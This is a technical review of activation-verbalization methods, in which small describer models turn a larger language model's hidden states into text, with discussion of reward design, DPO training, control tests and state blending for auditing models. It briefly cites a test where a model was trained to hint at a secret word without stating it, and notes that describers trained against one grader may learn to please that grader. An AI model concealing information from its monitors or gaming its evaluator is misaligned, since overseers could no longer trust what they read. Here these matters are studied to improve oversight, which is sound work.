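Word overlap may understate the effect of size. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) retrained UAV describers on a new collection of passages, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the target. This time Qwen3-32B graded each answer against the original passage on a scale from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.492 when it described its own states, Qwen3-4B scored 0.439, and Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.374, about a quarter lower than Llama-3.1-8B.

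### Targets up to 34B

With the describer fixed at Qwen3-4B, larger targets were no harder to describe. The average ROUGE-L score was 0.266 for Gemma-3-4B, 0.269 for Gemma-3-12B, 0.274 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.299 for Yi-1.5-34B, which has more than eight times as many parameters as the describer. With 1,500 test questions, the standard error of each average is about 0.007, so the two Gemma scores are indistinguishable, but Yi's lead is probably real. Yi's states may hold more of the passage, or they may be easier to describe for some other reason. Size alone doesn't explain the results, since Llama has fewer parameters than the larger Gemma and scored slightly higher.

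The questions behind these scores concern only what a short passage states, and a 4B model could answer them easily if it had the passage. The scores therefore don't show that a 4B model can express everything a 34B model represents, such as knowledge or inferences that the smaller model lacks.

Targets described their own states slightly better than the external 4B model did. For Llama-3.1-8B, self-description scored 0.286 against 0.274, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.002 to 0.022. For Gemma-3-4B, the interval included zero. For the 12B Gemma, the external describer took fewer resources to train but had a slightly higher validation loss. That loss is only a rough guide to quality, because Gemma and Qwen divide text into tokens differently, so their losses per token aren't quite comparable.

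Adapter-only transfer would further reduce the training needed, because it reuses a trained describer and trains only a new adapter. UAV tested it in both directions. A Qwen3-4B describer that had learned to answer questions about Qwen3-4B's own states scored 0.257 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.274 when both the adapter and the LoRA were trained on Llama. In the other direction, a LoRA from the Llama experiments scored 0.260 on Qwen's states, slightly above the 0.254 from full training. The LoRA seems to learn a general skill of answering questions from soft tokens, and little that is specific to one target. However, the Yi result came from full training, so there is no evidence yet that adapter-only transfer works for a target of that size. Each layer also needs its own adapter, so following a passage through all 60 layers of a model like gemma-4-31B would require 60 adapters.

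### The right topic with the wrong details

In a small test in UAV's paper, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-14B each graded 50 answers of every type against the original passages, once for topic and once for detail. For questions about facts, 64% to 70% of the answers passed for topic (at least 3 out of 5), but only 24% to 30% passed for detail. The scores printed beside the grades for fact questions match those of Qwen3-4B describing itself, so the grades probably measure self-description. A smaller describer of a larger model is unlikely to do better on details, where the external 4B model scored furthest below self-description.

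In one example, the passage reported that Syria, under pressure to leave Lebanon, had pulled its security forces out of several locations. The describer wrote that Lebanese security forces were moving into a refugee camp to keep out Palestinian refugees. It correctly mentioned Lebanon and security forces, but got wrong whose forces were moving, where they were going and why. Someone using the description to monitor a model would know roughly what the model had read about but would be misinformed about the event.

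Summaries did worst, with only 8% to 16% passing for topic. This seems inconsistent with the topic scores of around 0.9 in *Rep2Text*, but those came from 16-token snippets, and the graders and their instructions were different. All these percentages are imprecise because there were only 50 answers of each type. Still, they match the other tests in showing that exact facts are much harder to recover than the subject.

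### Training on better and worse reconstructions

When a UAV describer gives a wrong answer, there is no way to tell whether it misread the state or read it correctly and answered badly. Its training also uses one reference text at a time and weights every token equally, so it penalizes a wrong date no more than a wrong preposition.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* introduces a method called AVPO that addresses both problems. The describer first tries to reconstruct the passage from the hidden state, without seeing any question. A separate model, Qwen3-32B, then answers questions using only the reconstruction, which anyone can inspect. The describer first gets ordinary training on reconstruction, with the same kind of adapter as UAV, and then a second kind of training that compares its better and worse attempts.

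For each training passage $x$, the describer writes eight reconstructions. Each reconstruction $\hat{x}$ receives a reward:

$$R(x, \hat{x}) = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A$$

$G$ and $D$ score the answers to two questions about the passage, one about its gist and one about a detail. Qwen3-32B answers both from the reconstruction, then grades each answer against the original passage from 0 to 4, and the grades are divided by 4. $A$, the anchor score, is computed without a language model. A program lists the proper nouns and numbers in the passage and in the reconstruction, and $A$ is twice the number of matches divided by the total number of items in the two lists.

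The paper's example for $A$ has "Alice", "Paris" and "2024" in the original and "Alice" and "London" in the reconstruction. There is one match, so $A = 2/(3+2) = 0.4$. To complete the calculation, suppose the passage was "Alice moved to Paris in 2024" and the reconstruction was "Alice moved to London". The grader might give the gist answer 2 out of 4 and the answer about the city 0:

$$R = 0.35 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0 + 0.30 \times 0.4 = 0.295$$

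Another attempt, "Alice moved to Paris", has two matches, so $A = 4/5 = 0.8$. With 3 out of 4 for the gist and full marks for the city, its reward is 0.8525.

AVPO pairs the best attempt with the worst, provided their rewards differ by more than 0.2 and the better one has at least as high an anchor score. It won't choose a highly repetitive text as the better one. Training then uses direct preference optimization, or DPO, a standard method for learning from such pairs. If $z^+$ is the better text, $z^-$ the worse one and $h$ the hidden state, the describer $\pi$ learns to reduce this loss:

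$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z^- \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the describer from before the round began, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls when the probability of the better text, relative to its probability under the frozen copy, rises compared with that of the worse text. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls how close the describer stays to the frozen copy. After each round, the improved describer writes new attempts and the process repeats, for up to six rounds.

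Most of the improvement came from comparing good attempts with bad ones. In a test where Qwen3-4B described its own states, one round of DPO raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.334 and the detail score from 0.335 to 0.403. Training on only the better texts raised them to just 0.257 and 0.344. Including the anchor score in the reward also mattered. When the reward was the gist score alone, gist rose further, to 0.363, but the describer recovered fewer exact names and numbers than before.

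### A 0.6B describer for a 24B target

The most relevant test for small describers uses Mistral-Small-24B as the target. The smallest describer in the test, Qwen3-0.6B, has one fortieth as many parameters as the target, a ratio close to Lancaster's. Each score below is the average of the gist and detail grades over 1,560 test passages. The last column gives the share of AVPO reconstructions in which at least half of the four-token sequences were repeats.

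| Method and describer | Before DPO | After one round | Best round | Repetitive texts, best round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVPO, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.325 | 0.410 | 0.520 | 22.9% |
| AVPO, Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 | 30.3% |
| AVPO, the 24B target itself | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 | 55.5% |
| UAV, Qwen3-4B | 0.433 | no DPO | no DPO | not applicable |
| Activation Oracles, the 24B target itself | 0.496 | no DPO | no DPO | not applicable |
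| LatentQA, the 24B target itself | 0.516 | no DPO | no DPO | not applicable |

The 0.6B describer scored 0.520, slightly ahead of both older methods in which the 24B model describes itself. This is impressive for so small a model, but the comparison reflects training methods as much as size, because neither older method uses DPO. With AVPO's training, the 24B model scored 0.587 on its own states. The 0.6B describer's lead over LatentQA is also only 0.004. When the researchers repeated another experiment with five random seeds, the improvement from DPO varied by about 0.01 between runs, so the 0.6B describer and LatentQA are best treated as equal.

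Larger describers score higher without exception, both before DPO and after one round of it. The same was true after one round in a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B as the target and four describers from 0.6B to 24B. The 24B describer did best, even though it was three times as large as the target. The 4B model overtakes the 24B one only in the later rounds, so I hesitate to conclude that 4 billion parameters is enough.

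The 24B model may have lost its lead because this kind of training suited it badly, and a better training method could restore it. After its best round, more than half of the model's reconstructions were highly repetitive, up from 0.3% before DPO. The researchers also noticed that larger describers memorised the training passages more readily and were more sensitive to training settings.

The other reason is that Qwen3-32B both answered the questions and graded the answers, during training and in the final test. Repeated training against one grader can teach a describer to produce text that the grader scores highly. The Qwen describers might also have an advantage because a model from their own family reads their text. Zhao and colleagues compared Qwen3-32B's grades with those of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.3-70B on 2,000 answers, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.88.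 This is reassuring about the grading, but it doesn't show whether a different model, given the same reconstructions, would have answered as many questions correctly.

Some of the measurements that don't depend on Qwen are less favorable. Over successive rounds, the graded scores of the 4B describer of Llama-3.1-8B rose while its anchor score gradually fell. Its reconstructions got better at supporting Qwen's answers but worse at reproducing exact names and numbers. They also got longer, as they did for the 24B target, where the 0.6B describer's average rose from 28 words to 52. A longer text gives the answering model more to choose from, and that model is instructed to always give its best guess. Lancaster's describer also scored better when it continued past the end of its sentence.

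Results were similarly mixed when Llama-3.1-8B described its own states on unfamiliar material. GPT-4.1-mini graded how well the method identified what a harmful request was asking for, and four rounds of DPO raised that score from 0.64 to 0.77. On one-sentence summaries of patients, however, accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.27 for the patient's age and from 0.96 to 0.70 for sex. The answering model scored 0.20 and 0.70 on those questions without any reconstruction, so after DPO the reconstructions did not help it identify the patient's sex. One of them, for a teenager with chest pain, contained the phrase "presents with symptoms of painless symptoms, fever, and symptoms consistent with symptoms of". The method invented patients' names much less often than older methods did, usually because it left the name out.

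### Short passages and longer ones

In the title of the AVPO paper, "faithful" means faithful to the passage, which this report calls content-faithfulness. As with Lancaster's captions, a describer that reported the target's misreading of a passage would score lower for it. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* states that its descriptions read out recoverable information and do not causally explain what the target does. The scores are also imperfect measures of recovery, because they include whatever a describer can guess from the question and its training. UAV's runs with missing or mismatched states help separate those guesses from recovered information.

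The passages are also very short. Both UAV and AVPO limit them to 64 tokens, roughly two or three sentences. *Rep2Text* tested lengths of 8, 16, 32 and 64 tokens and recovered a smaller share of the words in passages longer than 16 tokens, although the reconstructions stayed close in meaning.

The vector is large enough to hold a longer text. Llama-3.1-8B's state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, and picking one token from its vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits. The state could therefore hold more than 3,800 tokens in principle. The loss more likely comes from what the target keeps in that state. The subject and the last few words are usually more useful for predicting the next word than the exact wording of an earlier sentence, and attention gives the model access to earlier positions when they are needed.

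The describers here were trained on states with at most 63 tokens before them, but auditing a model often involves conversations or documents with thousands of tokens. A describer could cover a long text piece by piece by reading the state at many positions. However, a state from the middle of a long conversation also carries traces of everything earlier, and none of the three papers tests whether a describer trained on short passages can interpret such a state.

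## Tests that swap, scramble or remove the hidden state

A describer can score well without using the hidden state. The wording of a question may reveal part of the answer, and a describer trained on half a million captions has learned what captions usually mention. To find out how much a score depends on the state, researchers replace or remove the state and measure how far the score falls.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a much lower score rules out |
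|---|---|---|
| No state | Gives the describer only its prompt or question | The question and the describer's training explain the score |
| Another input's state | Gives it a real state from a different photograph or passage | Any realistic state would do |
| Mean state | Gives it the average of many states | A generic description would score as well |
| Noise | Gives it random numbers with the length of a real state | Any vector of that length would do |
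| Permuted coordinates | Gives it the right numbers in the wrong order | Only the vector's length or range of values matters |
| Mismatched training | Trains a new describer on states paired with the wrong texts | Learning what the texts are usually like is enough |
| Random weights | Trains a new describer on states from an untrained target | What the target learned makes no difference |

Most of these tests only change the input to an existing describer. They take minutes to run, but several of them lower the score almost automatically.

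### Noise and permuted coordinates

A describer may fail on noise simply because its training included nothing similar. This is a serious problem with gemma-4-31B, whose states for different photographs have a cosine of 0.9867. If we scale every state to length 1, the part they all share makes up about 0.9867 of the squared length, so the part that distinguishes one photograph from another has a length of only √0.0133, or about 0.12. A random vector of length 1 lies about 1.4 from the shared part, roughly twelve times as far as a real state does.

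Lancaster's adapter would subtract the mean from this noise and process numbers far larger than any in its training data. *SRT Verbalizer v1* warns that the describer's output gets worse, with no error message, even when a user feeds it a real state without subtracting the mean. A fairer test would subtract the mean first and then replace what remains with noise of the same length.

Permuting the coordinates is a weak test for a similar reason. The adapter's first matrix, $W_1$, has a separate column of weights for each of the 5,376 coordinates. Shuffling the coordinates while keeping the weights fixed makes the adapter multiply each number by weights it learned for a different coordinate. Any describer that depends on particular coordinates must then fail, whether it normally describes the state well or badly.

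The failure doesn't mean that shuffling destroyed any information, either. If $P$ is the matrix that permutes the coordinates of a centred state $x$, then

$$(W_1 P^\top)(P x) = W_1 x$$

because $P^\top P$ leaves every vector unchanged. Shuffling the columns of $W_1$ in the same way would therefore restore every sentence exactly. The test can rule out only a describer that relies on properties that survive shuffling, such as the length of the vector. A describer like that could hardly have done so well in Lancaster's search.

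The online demonstration *A 0.6B model decodes a 31B model's hidden state* invites visitors to take apart gemma's hidden state but documents no results. Lancaster doesn't appear to have published what the describer writes when someone scrambles the state.

### The photograph describer's controls

A state from another photograph avoids the problem with noise, because it is exactly the kind of vector the describer learned to handle. Lancaster ran this test by shifting the 5,000 test states by one place, so that the describer received a neighbouring photograph's state each time. The sentences also shifted by one place. *SRT Verbalizer v1* gives the median rank of the right photograph in each condition:

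| State the describer receives | gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph's own state | 25 | 20 |
| Another photograph's state | 62,970 | 63,541 |
| The mean state | 59,408 | 59,911 |
| Random ranking, for comparison | about 61,644 | about 61,644 |

All four control results differ from the rank expected by chance by at most 2% of the gallery's size. Given the mean state, the describer wrote "A man is standing on a bench next to a basket" every time. Lancaster's live version lets visitors make a similar comparison by showing the description of an uploaded photograph beside what the describer writes with no state.

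The design of the system makes these results nearly inevitable. The describer receives only the vector and always chooses the most likely next token, so the same vector always produces the same sentence. If the state from photograph 8 replaces the one from photograph 7, the describer writes its sentence for photograph 8. Even a describer that had learned to call every dog a kettle would pass this test, so passing does not show that the descriptions are correct.

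The mean-state result also follows from the arithmetic. The adapter subtracts the mean from its input, which turns the mean state into a row of zeros. The soft tokens are then $W_2\,\mathrm{GELU}(b_1) + b_2$, which is constant, so every photograph gets the same sentence and therefore the same ordering of the gallery. If the 5,000 test photographs are scattered through that order, their median position will be near the middle whatever the sentence is.

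The controls are still worth running because they can expose mistakes in the experiment. If a programming error gave the describer the caption along with the state, or made the search favour the test photographs regardless of the query, the right photograph might rank well even with the wrong state. Lancaster's results make such errors unlikely. But the evidence that the sentences contain accurate detail is the rank of 25, not the controls.

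The sentence about the man on the bench shows what the describer writes when it has no information. It is fluent and specific, even mentioning a basket, so fluency and specificity are not evidence that the describer used information from the hidden state. The sentence will also sometimes be partly true, because COCO contains many photographs of people. An object-by-object check of the describer's sentences therefore needs this fixed sentence's accuracy as a baseline.

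### What UAV can answer without a state

Removing the hidden state is more informative when the describer has another source of information, such as the questions in *Universal Activation Verbalizer*. The paper compares six versions of the system and plots their scores in charts.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Untuned describer, no adapter | Poor, especially on questions about facts |
| Untuned describer, adapter with random weights | No better |
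| Untuned describer, adapter trained only to reconstruct passages | Slightly better |
| Training on mismatched states and texts | Not discussed in the text |
| Tuned describer, no state | Much better on classification, but weak on facts and summaries |
| Full system | Best on facts and summaries |

Classification scores hold up best when the hidden state is removed. The questions ask about things like tone or sentiment, and the reference answers often follow a pattern, so a describer can gain points by knowing the form of an answer. One reference answer is "The tone is confrontational and dismissive, as seen in terms like 'fraud' and 'bully.'" A describer that had learned the pattern but had no state might write "The tone is warm and supportive, as seen in terms like 'love' and 'thanks.'" This gets the tone and the quoted terms wrong, but 10 of its 14 words match the reference in order, which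 gives it a ROUGE-L score of 0.71. The example is extreme, since the full system averages only 0.289 on classification when Qwen3-4B describes Llama's states.

This is harder to do with questions about facts. Another test item asks which video games a person streams, and the answer is "NBA 2K and Grand Theft Auto V". Neither the question nor a familiar sentence pattern reveals those names. The tuned describer did much worse on such questions without the state, so UAV's factual answers depend at least partly on the state.

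However, the comparison probably understates what the describer could guess from the question alone, because the researchers tuned it with soft tokens and then removed them. A describer trained from the start without any hidden state would have had to learn to rely on the question. The control without visual information in *Latent-Lens* came closer to this.

The weak result for the reconstruction-only adapter is also ambiguous. The adapter may pass on too little information, or the untuned describer may not have learned to answer questions from soft tokens. Another UAV experiment suggests that training on the type of question matters a great deal. A system trained on classification and summaries had a BERTScore of only 0.143 on questions about facts, which rose to 0.366 after further training on such questions. The target's states were the same throughout, so missing information can't explain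 the lower score.

Zhao and colleagues measure guessing more directly in their later paper on AVPO, though only for Llama-3.1-8B describing its own states. The model that answers questions from a reconstruction also answered them with no text, which gives a floor, and with the original text, which gives a ceiling.

| Question | No text | Reconstruction after four rounds of DPO | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|
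| What a harmful request is asking for | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Category of harm | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Patient's main complaint | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Key clinical finding | 0.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The first two reconstruction scores are almost the same, but guessing explains much more of the second. However, even the original text scores only 0.85 for the category, so the reconstruction covers 88% of the distance between the guessing score and the original text's score. For the patient's complaint, it covers 45%. Scores for small describers would be easier to interpret with the same two reference points.

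The AVPO paper reports a simpler check for the 0.6B describer of Mistral-Small-24B. At most 0.3% of the describer's reconstructions were identical to one it wrote for a different passage. This rules out the possibility that it writes the same stock text for every passage, as Lancaster's does with the mean state. It doesn't show that differences between reconstructions correspond to differences between passages, which the gist and detail scores are meant to measure.

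### A program that only looks things up

A describer can also pass these tests without describing anything. For example, a program could store gemma's states for the 118,287 training photographs, each with one human caption. Given the state from a new photograph, it would find the most similar stored state and output its caption. If the new photograph showed a dog asleep on a sofa and the closest match showed a boy beside a dog, the program would output "a boy and his dog on a couch".

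This program passes every swap test. Given another photograph's state, it returns a caption that suits that photograph. The mean state always gets the same caption, and noise gets an arbitrary one. Shuffling the stored captions lowers the score to chance. But the program can only repeat sentences that people wrote about other photographs, and the boy in its caption is a confabulation.

Lancaster's project has built something close to this. For gemma's states, *SRT-NLA Activation Verbalizer* recommends looking up the nearest of 10,000 COCO captions over using the trained describer it documents, in which gemma describes itself. In a small test, the lookup ranked a caption about the right subject first for all five natural images. For a horse from CIFAR, a collection of tiny colour pictures, it returned "an old black and white photo with a person riding a horse". The horse is correct, but "black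 and white" probably describes the photograph the caption was written for.

The project also compared lookup with a trained describer numerically, again using self-description. RiverRider, in *srt-nla-av-v1*, trained a small adapter with which Qwen2.5-7B describes its own layer-20 states. To score a description, Qwen processes it as a new text, which produces a state $h$. The score compares this with the original state $v$, after subtracting the mean $\mu$ from both:

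$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos(h - \mu,\ v - \mu)\right)$$

Random texts scored 0.510 and paraphrases 0.799. On 200 new states, the describer's most likely output scored 0.586, while the nearest of 2,000 stored texts, which took no training to find, scored 0.715.

Part of the lookup's lead comes from the scoring method, because choosing the stored text with the most similar state is almost the same as choosing the text with the highest score. The describer can have a similar advantage if it writes many descriptions and keeps the best-scoring one. With 16 attempts it matched the lookup at 0.716, and with 64 it reached 0.777. So the describer can produce text that fits a state better than anything in the stored collection, but its first answer usually doesn't.

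In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) compared lookup with Activation Oracles, which are as large as the models they describe. They stored 26 million states from Gemma-2-9B together with the text around each one. GPT-4o-mini could search this collection and do simple arithmetic on the states, but it was not given the input that produced the state it had to describe. In one test, it had to identify the secret word that a version of Gemma had learned to hint at without saying. A single search found the word or a closely related one in 73% of attempts, averaged over 20 secret words, compared with 80% for the oracle. This result contradicts the claim in the paper's abstract that lookup outperformed the oracle on secrets. In another test, which was to detect whether a model assumed its user was male or female, lookup with a direction built from contrasting examples scored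 94%, compared with 91% for the oracle.

Balasubramanian and Feizi argue that trained describers may act as compressed databases of their training examples. Their results show that retrieval is enough to get scores like these, but not that the oracle works by retrieval, since two very different methods can give the same answer.

A better way to distinguish description from lookup is to use inputs unlike anything in the collection. Lookup struggled with summaries of bills before the US Congress until the researchers added some legal documents to the database. An equivalent test for photographs would combine familiar things in a way that no training caption does, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. A program that recites one stored caption could name the giraffe or the kitchen but not both, so a describer that named both would have done more than recall a single example. *SRT Verbalizer v1* doesn't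 report this test, or how well simple lookup would do in the photograph search. Testing lookup there would require no training, because the states and captions already exist.

A description can depend closely on the hidden state and still be mostly false. Hiskias Dingeto's *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) audited a describer trained in the same way as a natural language autoencoder, with the very small model Pythia-160M as its target. By the paper's measures, 48% of the describer's words were grounded in the hidden state, but only 6% were true of the text. This training rewards whatever helps a second model rebuild the state, so a false word can be useful if the second model has learned what it stands for. A swap test would detect that the description depends on the state but not that it is false, so passing such tests establishes only state-dependence.

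### Training a new describer on an untrained target

The tests that involve new training have precedents in research on other tools. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random label and trained probes to predict it from hidden states. The labels had no linguistic meaning, so a probe could succeed only by memorising which word had which label. If a probe did well on these labels, its success on real grammatical categories was weaker evidence that the model represented grammar.

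Training a describer on mismatched pairs is a less demanding control than Hewitt and Liang's. They gave a word the same label every time it appeared, so memorising the labels helped on new sentences. When states and texts are matched at random, there is no pattern to carry over, and the describer can only rely on what the texts are usually like. The result measures how much that general knowledge helps, but it can't show how much of a successful describer's ability comes from the adapter's hundreds of millions of parameters.

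Another test replaces the target model's learned weights with random ones to check whether a description depends on anything the target learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) applied this test to methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier. Some methods highlighted much the same parts whether the weights were learned or random, so their maps could not have been explaining what the classifier had learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found a similar problem with sparse autoencoders, which split hidden states into recurring features. Automated scoring rated features from language models with random weights about as interpretable as features from trained models.

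An untrained network's hidden state could still be worth describing, because it is a running total that starts with the input. Random layers add noise to that total but don't necessarily erase the input. If gemma had a trained image encoder and random language layers, the encoder's output would still be part of the state at layer 47. A new adapter might learn to recover much of that output, and the resulting describer would pass the swap and mean-state tests.

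A random-weight test would also guard against accidentally loading a model with random weights. *SRT-NLA Activation Verbalizer* warns that one standard loading command does this to gemma without reporting an error. Neither the photograph describer's published controls nor UAV's six-way comparison includes such a test. UAV randomises only the adapter's weights, which shows that the adapter needs training but doesn't measure what the target contributes.

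The most useful baseline still missing for the photograph describer is the same describer trained on the output of gemma's image encoder. This output has 5,376 numbers at each image position when it enters the language layers, so the adapter could keep its shape. If the median rank stayed near 25, the sentences would be captions of what the encoder had already extracted. A much worse rank would mean the language layers had added information or put it into a form the describer could use more easily. Swapping the states can't distinguish these cases, because the sentences would change with the states in both.

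## Tests that blend hidden states

Instead of swapping one hidden state for another, a researcher can mix two and watch how the description changes with the proportions. Suppose $x_A$ is the target's centred state for a photograph of a dog on a sofa, and $x_B$ is its centred state for a horse in a field. The blend is

$$x(a) = (1-a)\,x_A + a\,x_B$$

As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the describer's input moves in a straight line from the dog's state to the horse's (linear interpolation). The describer's sentence has to change somewhere along the line, and it could do so in at least three ways.

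| What the describer writes between the two photographs | What it might suggest | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| "A dog on a sofa" up to some point, then "A horse in a field" | The target's states form separate groups with a border between them | The describer always writes the most likely word |
| "A dog and a horse in a field" | The blend carries content from both photographs | Lancaster's vectors are averages, and averages add up |
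| "A man standing near a building" | The states in between have no clear content | The blend is too close to the mean state |

A sudden switch in the description can come from a gradual change in the describer's probabilities. For example, if the log-odds of "dog" over "horse" fall steadily from +4 to −4 across the blend, the probability of "dog" is 98% at the start, 88% a quarter of the way along, 50% in the middle and 12% at three quarters. A describer that always picks the likelier word writes "dog" until the middle and "horse" after it, and the rest of the sentence depends on that choice. Recording the probabilities would reveal the gradual change.

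A sentence that names both animals also has a simple explanation. Lancaster's vectors are averages over image positions, so if two photographs take up the same number of positions, the halfway blend of their averages equals the average over all the positions in both. The average for a real photograph of a dog beside a horse also includes some dog positions and some horse positions. The describer has learned from many photographs of two things, so it may describe the blend as if it were another such photograph.

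### Why a halfway blend is too short

Blending also shortens the vector. If two centred states are perpendicular and have length 1, their midpoint has length $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.25}$, or about 0.71. Gemma's centred states for different photographs are almost perpendicular, and their midpoint has about 0.72 of the usual length. A shorter centred vector is closer to the mean state, which always gets the same stock sentence, so the shorter length alone may explain a generic sentence at the midpoint.

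Mixing the raw states and centring afterwards gives the same blend, because the two weights add up to 1. But the problem is hard to see in the raw lengths, because mixing preserves the large part that all of gemma's states share. The raw midpoint is still 99.7% as long as the original states.

Researchers met this problem earlier in image generators that turn random vectors into pictures. According to *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016), a straight line between two such vectors passes through regions where random vectors are extremely unlikely to fall. In 100 dimensions, with each coordinate drawn from a standard normal distribution, a random vector almost always has a length between 8 and 12, but the midpoint between two of them has a length of about 7. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) reports that these short vectors often give washed-out pictures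 with little detail. *Semantic Interpolation in Implicit Models* (2017) describes the problem as a mismatch between training and testing. Lancaster's describer has the same mismatch, because every vector in its training came from a single photograph.

The usual remedy is to move along the surface of a sphere instead of cutting through it. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, spherical interpolation, or slerp, uses these weights:

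$$\mathrm{slerp}(a) = \frac{\sin((1-a)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,x_A + \frac{\sin(a\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,x_B$$

For two perpendicular vectors of length 1, both weights are 0.71 at the midpoint and the blend has length 1. With gemma, a researcher has to apply the formula to the centred states, because the raw states are only about 9 degrees apart. Slerp between the raw states is nearly a straight line and wouldn't restore the missing length.

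Slerp can overshoot when the two vectors differ in length, and extending it to more than two vectors takes an iterative method. A vector with the right length may still be unusable, which *Linear combinations of latents in generative models* (2024) illustrates with pictures generated from vectors of the most likely length. A simple control would be to shrink the dog's centred state to 0.71 of its length, without mixing in anything else, and have the describer describe the result. If that description is already generic, then mixing in the horse isn't what made the blend's description generic.

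### A map of averaged photographs

*A map of what a 27B understood*, an interactive page about Qwen3.8-27B rather than gemma, is the closest thing to a public blending experiment from Lancaster's project. It arranges 40,000 of the gallery's photographs on a flat map using UMAP, which tries to keep similar vectors near each other. When a visitor clicks on the map, the page averages the 1,024-number gallery vectors of the nearest photographs, about 48 of them, and Qwen3-0.6B describes the average.

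Each gallery vector has length 1, as *SRT Browser Read-Out Head (118K)* explains. If $n$ such vectors all have the same cosine $c$ with one another, the length of their average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

The average of 48 unit vectors has length 0.71 if every pair has a cosine of 0.5, and 0.14 if every pair has a cosine of 0. These cosines are only illustrations, because the page doesn't give the cosines between neighbouring photographs.

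If the cosine between each pair of vectors is 0.5, half of each vector's squared length comes from something all 48 photographs share, perhaps that they show kitchens. Averaging keeps this half and cuts the squared length of the individual half to a forty-eighth, so the shared part makes up about 98% of what remains. "A kitchen with a stove and a sink" would then be a good description of the average, and the lack of detail would be correct. If the cosine is 0, the photographs share nothing, and the average is close to the zero vector, with only a faint trace of each photograph. Scaling it back up to length 1 would multiply those traces by about seven and produce a vector that represents no scene in particular.

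According to the page, a point far from real photographs "drifts toward a generic scene rather than failing loudly". This is a serious problem for anyone reading the map, because the describer produces a fluent sentence either way. Showing the length of each average beside its description could fix this fairly easily. The describer's median rank of 18 comes from single photographs, so it doesn't measure how well the sentences fit the averages.

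There appear to be no published blending results for gemma-4-31B, either in *A 0.6B model decodes a 31B model's hidden state* or among the controls in *SRT Verbalizer v1*.

The project does have quantitative results for a related operation on the gallery search. For each of three classes, Lancaster built a direction from captions about the class, added it to an image's query vector in increasing amounts, rescaled the result to length 1 and searched again.

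| Strength of the added direction | Results in the chosen class | Original results that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% to 2.4% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 12% to 25% | 61% to 77% |
| 1 | 59% to 74% | 13% to 29% |
| 2 | 85% to 91% | 1% to 3% |

Random directions of the same length had almost no effect on the share of photographs in the chosen class, so the caption directions carry meaning. But the search ranks photographs by a dot product, which changes smoothly as the query moves, so we should expect gradual change. Averaging over many queries would also smooth out any remaining jumps.

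### Sentences between sentences

Researchers hoped that intermediate vectors would have intermediate meanings before describers existed. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) studied autoencoders, which compress a sentence into a vector and reconstruct the sentence from it. They blended the vectors of two sentences and decoded the points between them. With an ordinary autoencoder, one point between a sentence about buying groceries and a sentence about loving horses decoded to the nonsensical "horses are to buy any animal".

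They then trained a variational autoencoder, which encodes each sentence as a small cloud of points instead of a single one. For a sentence $s$ and a vector $z$, training raises

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid s)}[\log p(s \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid s)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction from points in the cloud $q$. The second penalises clouds that stray from a fixed distribution $p(z)$. This packs the clouds together and leaves few gaps between them. In this model, the path from "he was silent for a long moment" to "it was my turn" passed through grammatical sentences about quiet, darkness and a pause. Bowman and colleagues had trained the decoder to produce a plausible sentence from every reasonably likely point, so the smooth path resulted partly from this training.

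Lancaster's training has no such term and does not otherwise reward sensible sentences from blends. The describer may produce them anyway, because much of its fluency comes from the pretrained language model. *Optimus* (2020), which built autoencoders from pretrained language models, compares variational and ordinary versions on a path from a sentence about a girl with toys to one about children watching a train. The variational version's sentences changed more smoothly, but the ordinary version's were also grammatical all the way, including "the children are watching a playhouse". Readable sentences all along the line are therefore weak evidence about the underlying vectors.

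A fluent description of a blend is also hard to score, because a blend has no true caption to compare it with. In *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models*, Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023) trained an adapter and a language model to describe vectors that represent films, including films that don't exist. To score a description, they converted it back into a vector and compared that with the original. On an interpolation task, the average cosine similarity was 0.89, and people rated the output between 0.82 and 0.85 out of 1. However, the model had trained on that task, and cosine similarity didn't follow human judgment closely. On a task about the similarities between two films, it was still 0.86, while the human ratings fell to about 0.4.

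### What language models do with blended states

Researchers can measure how the target model responds to a blend without using a describer. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the states of two prompts at the last token after the first layer, mixed them in 50 different proportions, and put each blend back into the model. They then measured how far the state after the last layer had moved from its original value.

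Janiak and colleagues gradually blended one prompt's hidden state into another's in Qwen2-0.5B. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. They call the flat stretches stable regions. When the prompts were similar, as with "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate.

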